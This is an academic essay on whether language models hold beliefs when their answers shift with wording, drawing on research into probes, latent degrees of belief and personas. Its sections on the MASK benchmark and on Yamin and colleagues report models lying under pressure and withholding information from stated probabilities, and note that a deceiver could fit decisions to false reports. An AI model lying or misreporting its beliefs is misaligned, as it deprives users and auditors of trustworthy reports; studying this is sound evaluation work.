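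An objector can accept the comparison and conclude that people also lack beliefs on the questions where their answers vary. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that have long divided politicians, and choose answers almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Zaller and Feldman disagree, because the teacher clearly had thoughts about spending, but they also deny that most people have a single "true attitude" that a survey could uncover. The survey evidence therefore shows that instability doesn't separate models from people, but not that either has a definite belief on the questions where their answers vary.

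One difference between the teacher and the model is memory. A friend who had heard both opinions could remind the teacher of the earlier one, and the teacher would probably recognise it. A new instance of the model can only read a transcript of what another instance wrote. The experiment in the park suggests that people remember their opinions less well than they think, so this difference is smaller than it appears.

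How people respond to noticing a contradiction matters more. Most participants who immediately spotted a reversal changed their rating, typically saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. People find it embarrassing to contradict themselves, partly because others will trust them less, so they try to correct the contradiction. A model may also apologise and settle on one answer when a user points out a contradiction. But the next user who says "unacceptable" will be talking to a new instance and will probably get the old answer.

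People also act on their opinions. If the teacher campaigns for school funding every year, a friend could reasonably say that the May answer was the settled view and the June answer a passing mood. A model that only answers a hospital's questions has no comparable record, although one that works as an agent, booking staff or editing patient leaflets, might build one. But a commitment theorist who lets the campaigning determine which of two sincere answers is the belief has given up step 1, because sincerely avowing something would then not be enough for believing it.

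The model's answers may also shift for different reasons than the teacher's. Each of the teacher's answers rested on a reason the teacher accepted. Replacing "wrong" with "unacceptable" gives a model no reason to think better of lying, and much of the shift that Huang measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a tendency to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased. Trivial changes in wording also affect people's answers, so this is a difference of degree. It still weakens the comparison, because we are more willing to say that someone has a divided mind when there are reasons on both sides.

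### Neither believing nor failing to believe

Perhaps neither answer is the belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel defends this kind of view about people whose words and actions conflict. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But her black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them says something insightful than when a white student does.

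On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, a person can have only some of the dispositions that make up a belief. Juliet has the ones that show in debate but lacks many of the others. Schwitzgebel concludes that it isn't quite right to say either that she believes in the intellectual equality of the races or that she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that rarely crashes except after a print job. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation. A careful owner would explain when it crashes rather than insist on calling it stable or unstable.

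The model with the eight prompts seems similar. It usually says that the lie is wrong when the question contains "wrong", and usually denies it otherwise, and there may be no further fact about what it believes. A relative who is about to ask "Is it wrong?" can say, for practical purposes, that the model thinks the lie is wrong, but the hospital's auditor needs to know how the answers vary with the wording. Schwitzgebel also gives a reason to distrust figures such as 0.54. Someone can fall short of the full pattern in many ways, and a single number doesn't record which dispositions are missing.

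In a later paper, Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, applies this approach to language models. He thinks that full belief involves conscious experience, which models may not have, so he defines a substitute called belief*, for which the right behaviour is enough. Roughly, a model believes* *p* if it meets these conditions:

- It consistently affirms *p* when someone asks.
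- It often brings in *p* where *p* is relevant to something else.
- It draws the obvious conclusions from *p* together with its other beliefs*.
- It rarely denies *p*, denies what plainly follows from *p*, or claims not to know.
- It keeps doing all this unless it receives new evidence against *p*.

Schwitzgebel judged that, by this standard, the models of early 2025 did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France but fell short in general. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes below them. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first said iron, then worked out in the same reply that the answer was cobalt. Current models are much less likely to make chemistry mistakes like this. But any model that answered the eight prompts as in the table would still fail the conditions on affirming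 and denying *p*.

A defender of the commitment view might instead say that the model's belief shifts with the question, so that it believes the lie is wrong when the question uses "wrong" and acceptable when the question uses "unacceptable". Schwitzgebel rejects the same proposal about Juliet because it doesn't account for her general attitude. We can ask what she believes about race even while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about it, and the proposal gives us no way to answer. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to install a model wants to know what the model thinks about lying to patients before anyone has asked it.

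Commitment theorists still have good reasons to resist the in-between verdict. The model told the family, without qualification, that comforting lies are wrong. The family can ask it why, and they can complain if they learn it told the ward manager the opposite. The hospital's reply that the model is in an in-between state may accurately describe the model's tendencies, but it doesn't answer the complaint.

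The verdict also fits badly with how people describe their own beliefs. If someone asks Juliet whether she believes the races are equally intelligent, she will consider the evidence and say yes. "Kind of" would be a strange answer from someone who finds the evidence conclusive. Borgoni (2014), in *Dissonance and Irrationality*, argues that the in-between account gets these self-descriptions wrong and fails to capture the conflict in such a person's mind. She prefers to say that, in the relevant cases, the person has two contradictory beliefs. Schwitzgebel had already objected that this is confusing unless we specify in which respects Juliet believes each thing, and that once we have done so, saying she has two beliefs explains nothing more.

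Schwitzgebel accepts that avowing something commits the speaker to living up to it, and he takes this as a reason not to treat the avowal as the belief. He worries that if philosophers count people as believing whatever they sincerely judge, people will too easily regard themselves as free of racism. The same worry applies to AI companies, which could quote a model's best answers as proof of what it values.

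Juliet's case differs from the model's, however, because her avowals all agree and only her conduct conflicts with them. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne uses "intellectualism" for the view that people in her position believe what they say, and argues against it. Even if intellectualism is right about Juliet, it only gives us a reason to trust her words over her conduct. That doesn't help with the model, whose words conflict with each other.

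The assent version of the commitment view can accept much of what Schwitzgebel says. Readiness to say yes is a disposition, and the model has it under some wordings but not others. The assent version would then be a narrow dispositional account, on which only dispositions to avow things count. Schwitzgebel notes that Rudolf Carnap and Wilfrid Sellars were attracted to such a view. A defender who accepts this has to give up step 1, because a single avowal no longer determines what the model believes. That seems a reasonable concession for a model that only produces text, since nearly everything it does is a kind of speech.

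A defender of the status version can't reply in the same way, because being answerable for a claim is not a tendency that a speaker has under some wordings and lacks under others. If the model can make assertions at all, it became answerable for one claim when it replied to the family and for the opposite claim when it replied to the manager. The defender must therefore accept that the model is committed to both, unless she can show that the family and the manager were not talking to the same believer.

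## Is the belief whatever lies behind the answers?

A nurse who gets three different blood pressure readings from one patient treats each as an imperfect measurement and estimates the pressure from all three. Some researchers treat a model's answers in the same way. On their approach, no single answer is the belief, so step 1 of the objection is false, and conflicting answers are no more puzzling than conflicting readings. The average of 0.54 for the eight prompts was a crude estimate of this kind, and it depended on which prompts the researcher happened to include. A better method needs evidence that the answers all measure one thing. Researchers have looked for that evidence in the pattern of a model's answers and decisions, and in the activity of its network.

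### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder look for the belief in behaviour. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and holds that belief. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this view to ChatGPT. Wilder argues in a blog post that a system's actions must also make sense given what it believes. Predictability alone would not be enough, because a model that said "no" to every question would be perfectly predictable, but we could learn nothing from its answers about what it believed.

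In one of their cases, the model reads a profile of a 70-year-old man with no diabetes, high blood pressure or history of heart disease. It answers sixteen prompts about him:

- Three ask how likely he is to have chronic kidney disease: as a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as one of five ranges.
- One asks whether to screen him for the disease.
- Four ask the same, but add a rule to screen anyone whose probability of having it is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
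- Four offer a bet that he has the disease.
- Four ask whether to screen him, given how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

The last twelve form matched sets. If *p* is the probability that he is ill, a bet that wins *r* points if he is ill and loses one point if he isn't gains *rp* − (1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The right choice is therefore the same whether the model is offered a bet that wins four points, given a rule to screen at 20%, or told that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test.

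Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number *z* between 0 and 1 lies behind all sixteen answers about this patient. They call it a latent belief, meaning one that nobody observes directly. For the yes-or-no decisions, each prompt *j* has its own curve:

logit Pr(yes to prompt *j* | *z*) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ logit(*z*)

Here logit(*x*) is ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto all the real numbers. The value *a*ⱼ measures how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and *b*ⱼ measures how sharply its answers change as *z* rises. Suppose *a* is 2.77 and *b* is 2 for the plain question about screening. The model then recommends screening 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1, 50% when *z* is 0.2 and 88% when *z* is 0.4. If *a* and *b* were three times as large, the figure at 0.2 would still be 50%, but the other two would be under 1% and over 99%. The model would behave almost as if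 it had a rule to screen everyone above 0.2. Stronger models came closer to behaving this way.

The researchers require *b* to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act on it. Without restrictions on the curves, one number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would be uninformative. They also assume that the model's stated probability equals *z* on average, which sets the scale of *z*.

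They collected 500 cases in each of three domains: the patients, social science experiments whose results the model had to predict, and moments from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. For each of nine models, they estimated the curves from four fifths of the cases and kept the rest for testing. In the test cases, they worked out *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also worked out *z* from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

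For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (the *R*²). Both measures were far lower for weak models. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a domain and a type of instruction that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the curves. If a model had held one belief for betting and another for medicine, adding a second hidden number should have improved the predictions, but it did not noticeably do so.

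The best models could also summarise *z* themselves, in the probability they stated. Suppose a *z* inferred from all the other answers gives a concordance of 0.90, and one inferred only from the stated probability gives 0.87. Guessing gives 0.50, so the stated probability achieves 0.37 of the 0.40 improvement over guessing, or about 93%. For the best models in the study, the actual figure was over 90%.

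### Contradictions that follow a pattern

The models may still have contradicted themselves. Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance of happening, then turns down a bet that would win two points if it happens and lose one if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.8 points on average, so the two answers are inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent rule, perhaps because of something like caution about risk. Their method records this as a difference between the two prompts' curves, not as a second belief.

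A model could therefore give opposite answers to two equivalent prompts in a wide middle range of cases and still get a perfect concordance. High concordance shows that a model's contradictions are orderly, but they could still be common. The halfway points provide the evidence that contradictions are rare in the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Terra's halfway points were close to the instructed thresholds whether the prompt gave a rule, a bet or a comparison of costs, so the wording made little difference to its decisions.

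A researcher could apply the same method to the nurse example by asking about hundreds of lies, some cruel and some kind, and estimating a *z* for each. The model might call a lie "wrong" once *z* passes 0.3, but "unacceptable" only once it passes 0.7. It would then call a comforting lie with a *z* of 0.5 wrong but not unacceptable, which would explain the contradiction. Huang's analysis of moral dilemmas already has this form, with a stance for each dilemma and a shift for each wording.

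But we would still not know whether the model believes that the lie is wrong. In the kidney cases, the model's stated probability sets the scale for *z*. For the lie, the researcher could ask for the probability that it is wrong or that it is unacceptable, and the model might give 80% for one and 40% for the other. Keeling and Street's complaint about privileging one prompt applies here too, but less strongly, because the order of the lies would be the same on either scale. The model could have a stable view that the nurse's lie is worse than a lie about a surprise party and better than one that hides a treatable illness, without having a stable view that the nurse's lie is wrong.

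Each of Smolin and Wilder's tasks is a single decision about an uncertain matter of fact, not a contested opinion. Every prompt told the model to reason before answering, which greatly reduced the effect of wording in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the kidney decisions, the option to screen or to accept the bet always came first, so a constant bias towards the first option would only have raised *a* and gone unnoticed. Their results are good evidence that strong models have something like degrees of belief about patients and werewolves, but give only some reason to expect the same for moral questions.

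### Decisions that reveal more than the report

If *z* is the belief, a model can misreport it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by asking models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. Suppose a model gives two hundred patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model had information about them that it left out of its report.

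In all four medical settings, each of the four models' decisions contained information about who was ill that was missing from its stated probabilities, though the amount was mostly small for the stronger models. Using the decision along with the stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by about 15% for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout.

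Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives smokers a 50% chance of a disease and non-smokers 20%, and treats a patient as equally likely to be either, it should give that patient a 35% chance. The models, including those whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well, missed such targets by much more than a simple statistical program did. So a model can act on its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with one another.

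Someone who identifies the belief with *z* gives up the commitment view, because nobody asserted *z*. This makes little difference for strong models and factual questions. A commitment theorist can say that the model is committed to the probability it states, and that this commitment happens to predict most of what it does. She can even use *z* to estimate what a model would say to a prompt that nobody has tried. But if the stated probability differed from *z*, she would have to count the stated probability as the belief.

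### Looking inside the network

Yamin and colleagues concede that a sophisticated deceiver could pass their tests by making every decision fit a false report. The deception might still leave a trace in the network, which is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein look there. They also point out that the usual ways of getting honest reports from people don't carry over to models. An experimenter can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. But researchers who have a model's weights can record and alter everything that happens inside it, which nobody can do with a brain.

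Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** The representation should mark claims correctly where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise its beliefs could not help to explain its success.
- **Coherence:** The claims it marks as true should be consistent, and rewording a claim without changing its meaning should not change the mark. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
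- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use:** The model should rely on the representation to produce its output. If researchers switch the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

Meeting one condition is not enough. An earlier probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell was accurate on claims such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated claims, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so it was not tracking truth. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as consistent as one that tracks truth.

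The coherence condition applies the objection's standard of consistency to the inside of the model. If the internal mark on "the lie is wrong" changes when the question uses "unacceptable", the network's view is no more settled than its answers. If the mark stays the same, the model has a settled view but misreports it under some wordings. Researchers therefore have to measure the mark across wordings to find out whether a hidden belief answers the objection.

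In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions. They trained probes on the models' activity, including the activity of single attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. In large models, accuracy was strong. Pushing the activity along the direction a probe had identified reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across domains, as uniformity requires, but coherence was only moderate.

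Mendozza and Søgaard take these results to support the view that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. That seems fair for the capital of France. But the results are weakest on the condition that matters most to the objection, so they don't help much in finding a steady belief behind unsteady answers. Researchers can also check accuracy only on settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they can't use claims such as "humans have free will" for this, although people would like to know what models think about such claims. Reading off a belief about the nurse would mean trusting a probe on a question very different from those on which researchers had checked it.

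Internal states can also change with the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma 3 the conversation in which an assistant comes to call itself a god, but they first ran a simpler test. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. True and false answers then switched places along the internal direction that had separated them. That direction might only have tracked which answer the user expected, so they trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day conversations together. The new probe's readings still flipped as Gemma took each side of a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious. The original conversations had weaker effects on a smaller Gemma model and hardly any on the smallest.

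Lampinen and colleagues think the flips reflect the role the model is playing, not a change in what it believes. If they are right, we can't use the measure to learn what the model believes apart from the role. Some internal changes may just be a response to evidence. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that text in the prompt shifts the internal direction for truth more when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training than when the two agree.

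A model may also have more than one hidden state that could count as its belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models rarely withdraw a wrong answer, even when they have the knowledge to correct it. A model's internal state tends to mark the answers it keeps as correct and the answers it withdraws as incorrect, whether or not they are. Altering this state affects whether the model withdraws the answer. So a model could store the right answer in its weights while a different state guides what it does next, and a representationalist would have to say which of these is the belief.

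Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that probes of three models' internal states gave better calibrated probabilities than the models' own forecasts. (Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) The models may therefore know more than they state. But researchers often train probes on the correct answers, and Yamin and colleagues warn that this brings in outside information. Some of the improvement may come from the probe's training rather than from the model's beliefs.

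### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods of this kind are too fragile to establish what a model believes unless researchers also study its behaviour in many settings. Their main worry is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, a state described by the philosopher Michael Bratman. A defence lawyer might accept that her client is innocent, and plan the trial on that basis, without believing it. A model's acceptances could influence its output, occur in many domains and be fairly coherent, so they could meet much the same conditions as its beliefs.

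Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To find out which the hospital's model has, a researcher could tell it that a wrong answer would lead to a lawsuit, and separately show it the survey of dying patients. If only the threat of a lawsuit changes its answer, the state behind the answer looks like acceptance. A probe trained on true and false sentences could not show whether that state is a belief or an acceptance.

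Friedman and Duede make a similar point about fragmented belief, the idea that one mind can hold different beliefs for different contexts. Their criticism of probes seems right, but studying behaviour doesn't answer the objection either. They recommend changing the wording and order of the prompt, among other variations, and we already know that these changes can alter the answers. A model that switches from "wrong" to "acceptable" when the question changes has no belief about the lie if a belief must be the same in every context, but it may have two if beliefs can be fragmented. More observations of the model will not settle which definition to use.

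The two methods can still help each other. Researchers could train a probe to recover *z* instead of the correct answer, so that it would detect whatever guides the model's decisions, true or false. Smolin and Wilder suggest something similar when they say studying behaviour helps to specify what to look for inside the model.

### What a lie has to contradict

The hospital's auditor wants to know whether the model lied to the ward manager. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a test for lying in *The MASK Benchmark*, which has to establish what a model believes as well as what it says.

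Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic task in which the truth would be inconvenient, such as writing a press statement. They then ask three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no. They use another model to record what each reply implies about the fact. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict or amount to "I don't know", the researchers record "no belief" and don't count the statement under pressure as a lie. They don't count evasive statements as lies either.

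The models in the study date from early 2025 or before. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o each pressure prompt ten times, it lied at least once on 63% of the prompts, so chance partly determined whether a given conversation contained a lie. After removing the pressure, they asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the test 83.6% of the time, excluding evasive replies.

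Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as whatever stays the same across several neutral answers, not as any single answer. They found that larger models passed this consistency check more often. Smolin and Wilder see their results as support for tests like MASK. The results do support such tests for questions of fact, because a strong model's view of something like the poverty rate is usually steady enough for a statement to contradict it.

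Ren and colleagues deliberately left out matters of opinion, and the eight invented prompts about the nurse show how testing a model's opinions could go wrong. Prompt 1 got a "yes" 92% of the time, so there is about a 78% chance (0.92³) that the model would call the lie wrong in all three of three runs. Prompt 8 got a "yes" only 15% of the time, so there is about a 61% chance (0.85³) that the model would call the lie acceptable in all three. An auditor who used prompt 1 would probably conclude that the model lied when it told the manager that comforting lies are acceptable, while one who used prompt 8 would probably conclude that it was honest. The indirect questions might expose the conflict, but the auditor would then conclude that the model had no belief on the matter, and the accusation of lying would fail.

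Under that verdict, a model that often contradicts itself can have a low rate of lying because it has few beliefs to lie about. Of all the models tested, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights had the lowest rate of lying, at 13%, but also the lowest rate of explicit honesty, at 14%. In the remaining cases, it was evasive or had no consistent belief. A hospital that compared models only by how often they lied would have chosen this one. Ren and colleagues therefore also compared the models after removing the cases without a belief.

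### Telling a lie from a change of wording

When a model makes a false statement under pressure, the pressure might have little to do with it, because a pressure prompt also changes the wording. An auditor could check this by comparing the effect of the pressure with that of neutral rewordings.

Suppose a model says that the poverty rate was above 5% in 88% to 97% of runs, depending on how a neutral question is worded, but in only 10% of runs when it writes a minister's press release. Rewording the neutral question changed the answer far less, so the pressure of writing for the minister is the likely cause, and the model had a steady view without it. In the nurse case, the neutral answers already range from 15% to 92%. If the model told a manager who dislikes complaints that the lie is wrong in only 20% of runs, the auditor could not say whether it was trying to please him or reacting to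 his phrasing. Lying also requires an intention to mislead, which Ren and colleagues build into their scenarios but don't test separately.

Self-deception requires stable statements and stable behavior. Martin's avowal gap was clear because he always gave the same answer and always hid the bottles. Suppose the hospital has its model draft letters to dying patients, and the drafts regularly contain comforting lies. If the model says such lies are wrong however the question is worded, it resembles Martin, and the auditor can show it the letters and ask for an explanation, as Martin's wife did with the bottles.

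If the model's answers about comforting lies change with the wording of the question while its letters stay the same, it has no consistent stated view for the letters to conflict with. It would be simpler to say that the model treats such lies as acceptable but doesn't reliably say so. If it always says they are wrong but writes them only when the letter template has a certain heading, its behaviour is too erratic to reveal a contrary belief. The hospital should fix this failure to do what it says, but nobody has found the contrary belief that would make the model self-deceived.

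The same caution applies to internal evidence. A probe might reveal an apparent avowal gap by marking a claim as false while the model is asserting it, but the reading would have to hold steady across many conversations before it could show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. A reading that reverses when the model takes the other side of an argument, as in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, does not reflect a settled state either. Even if the reading held steady, an auditor who compares conversations would have to assume that they all involve the same believer, and Smolin and Wilder found that answers based on the same passage of reasoning agreed more closely than answers based on different ones.

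## Do the contradictions disappear once we ask whose belief it is?

Two nurses on the same ward can disagree about whether comforting lies are wrong without either contradicting herself. Perhaps the family and the ward manager were also talking to different believers. If so, no single believer both affirmed and denied that such lies are wrong, and step 2 of the objection is false. An auditor who accused the model of lying to the manager would be comparing one believer's statement with another's belief.

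This reply needs an account of what the believers are. The main candidates are the trained weights, the instance and the persona.

### The weights, the conversation and the character

When people say "Claude thinks that lying is wrong", they seem to be using "Claude" to refer to the thing that a company trained and a hospital installed. That suggests the belief belongs to the weights. The weights store whatever the model learned in training about Paris or lying, so every instance can draw on it.

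Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead that we are talking to something tied to a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his reasons for denying that we are talking to the weights. Weights define an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. They stay the same throughout a conversation, while whatever the family is talking to learns the patient's name. They also produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no coherent description fits all of it. Goldstein and Lederman agree that we can't predict a model's behaviour well by attributing one set of beliefs and desires to its weights.

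That last reason is close to the objection itself, but these philosophers take the inconsistency as a sign that people were looking for the beliefs in the wrong place. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein says that each conversation is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. On his view, beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour needs them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology needs them to explain the data.

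An instance, the run of a model on one conversation, is not tied to a particular machine. Servers in different cities may handle successive replies, and one server handles many conversations at once. Chalmers allows the model to change too. If a company passes a hard question to a different model halfway through a conversation, the new model continues from the transcript, and Chalmers still counts a single believer.

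Beckmann and Butlin count two, because a model uses more than the transcript. As it processes each word, it stores intermediate results that it uses for later words. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and the line ended with that word. A different model that took over mid-line would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

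Their own proposal concerns personas, meaning stable characters that recur and have broadly coherent beliefs and values. On the instance-persona view, a new believer begins when the character changes during a conversation. On the model-persona view, one believer is present in every conversation where the same character is active. They compare the model-persona view to the television series *Pantheon*, in which a company runs several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind at once. The copies know nothing of each other, but viewers recognise them all as him.

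Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led the model to describe itself as a conscious being. They altered the stored results for the assistant's earlier words, but not the words, and then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results and a language model every time with the altered ones. So a persona can depend on something the transcript doesn't show. Beckmann and Butlin take the instance view and both persona views seriously and don't choose between them.

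### If every answer is part of a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give the characters a larger role. Their paper, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describes the model as a simulator that can produce many characters. On their account, a character can appear to have beliefs, but the system producing it has none of its own. They write that with a conversational model "it is role-play all the way down", so the usual helpful assistant is as much a character as Rosa the hospice nurse.

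Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, adds that the model doesn't settle on one character at the start. Because the program draws tokens at random, he thinks it is better to picture the model as playing a set of characters that fit the conversation so far. On this view, if one run of the question about the nurse begins with "Yes" and another with "No", both answers belong to characters who still fit the conversation when the question arrived.

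If every avowal belongs to a character the model is playing, the contradiction disappears, but the model's answers are then not its own beliefs, which is what the objection concluded. A commitment theorist who still wants to attribute beliefs has to attribute them to the characters.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that this claim is plausible. They start from a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen who dislikes bards. We could predict the game by attributing beliefs to the queen, but we predict it better by attributing them to Roberta, who is pretending. Keeling and Street reject the parallel explanation for language models, in which the model has a mind and the character does not. They think the character arises between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other,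 and that we need to attribute beliefs to the character to predict the conversation efficiently.

Keeling and Street are replying to Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Birch points out that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might process successive steps of one conversation, with only a text record connecting them. A doctor who takes over a patient with nothing but the notes is not a continuation of the previous doctor. Keeling and Street answer that two runs of the same model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories and dispositions. That seems right, and it makes a believer that lasts through a conversation plausible. But the duplicate doctors should also give the same answer to the same question, however someone words it.

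### One case and several trains of thought

Smolin and Wilder tested how much instances of one model differ from each other. They gave a model a case, such as a moment in a game of Werewolf, and told it to reason about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, without telling it to commit to a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning for each case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. They ran two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases in each of the three domains, which gave 750 probabilities per model per domain.

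The statistic they report is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between groups:

ICC = variance between passages / (variance between passages + variance within passages)

The ICC was typically around 0.5, so about half of the variation in a model's answers on a single case came from which passage it had just written. Suppose the answers on one case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a variance of 100. With an ICC of 0.5, two answers that follow the same passage typically differ by √(2 × 50), or 10 points, and two that follow different passages by √(2 × 100), or about 14. The reasoning therefore affects the answers, but they still vary a good deal when the reasoning is identical.

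Smolin and Wilder also asked their full set of sixteen questions after each passage, and used some of the answers to predict the others. Predictions usually kept some accuracy when they were based on answers given after a different passage about the same case, but they were generally better, sometimes much better, when based on answers given after the same passage. The researchers conclude that instances of a model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to distinguish them.

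The shared weights may explain less of the similarity than this suggests, because any competent model that read the same patient's record would give a similar probability of kidney disease. Measuring what the weights contribute would require comparing predictions across passages with predictions from another model's answers. Because all five passages had the same opening prompt, the experiment measures how far instances diverge through their own reasoning, not the effect of rewording the prompt.

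It does support the instance view on uncertain questions of fact. Two instances can reason their way to suspecting different players, and someone who wants to predict how one of them will vote should look at that instance's own reasoning. Similarly, two doctors from the same medical school can weigh a patient's symptoms differently.

### A new believer for every wording

Asking whose belief it is resolves the contradictions that come from a change of character, whether or not the character counts as a believer. If Rosa is a believer, she approves of comforting lies and the assistant doesn't, so two speakers disagree. Beckmann and Butlin would more likely call Rosa a shallow role that the assistant is playing, in which case her answer was never a sincere avowal.

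When a model's character changes more deeply within a conversation, it is harder to say whether one believer has changed or a new one has replaced it. People who knew Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his skull, said he was "no longer Gage", but we still count him as the same man. A model's new character also has access to everything that came before it in the conversation, which is a reason to count one believer who has changed. Either way, no believer holds both of the contradictory beliefs at the same time.

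The instance view is less useful when the contradictions come from rewording. On this view, the eight prompts about the nurse, run 100 times each, involved 800 believers. Of these, 432 thought the lie was wrong and 368 did not, and none contradicted itself. But each believer gave only one answer, so its belief doesn't help predict any later answer. To predict what the model will tell the next visitor, a hospital has to look at how the answers depend on wording, and the 800 beliefs add nothing to that.

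The instance view is more useful in longer conversations. An instance that has called the lie wrong will probably go on to say that the nurse should apologise. It can also contradict itself if the manager asks both questions in the same conversation.

Even so, the conflict still arises before the instance has said anything on the subject. Suppose the manager has spent ten minutes drafting a rota with the model and is about to ask about comforting lies. We copy the conversation then, and ask one copy whether the lie is wrong and the other whether it is unacceptable. If the rates of "yes" are 0.92 and 0.35, as they were for the first and fourth of the eight prompts, the copies will disagree about 63% of the time (0.92 × 0.65 + 0.08 × 0.35). Even if we count them as two believers from then on, there was only one when we made the copy. The commitment view includes what a speaker *would* sincerely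 assert, and this one would probably have asserted *p* or not-*p* depending on a single word.

A defender could count only what the instance has said as its beliefs. But then the instance had no belief about nurses or the capital of France until someone asked. The view would also imply that the Muscovite who thinks the purges are wrong but keeps quiet does not believe they are wrong.

She could also say that each wording produces a different believer, but then nobody could ever contradict themselves. The teacher who wanted more government spending in May and less in June would count as two people, each with consistent beliefs.

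Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, shows how easily the division can go too far, leaving believers that last for one token and can't finish asserting anything. He notes that an engineer could in principle swap models at every token and would probably still get coherent text, so he suggests that if Chalmers's conversational threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens.

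### What would justify counting two

We can count human believers by their bodies, before anyone speaks. A rule for models should also settle the number in advance, so it can't count two believers merely because two answers conflict. Goldstein and Lederman's approach suggests a suitable test. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, we should look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from fairly simple and coherent sets of beliefs, without dividing the system too finely. Keeling and Street use a similar standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them.

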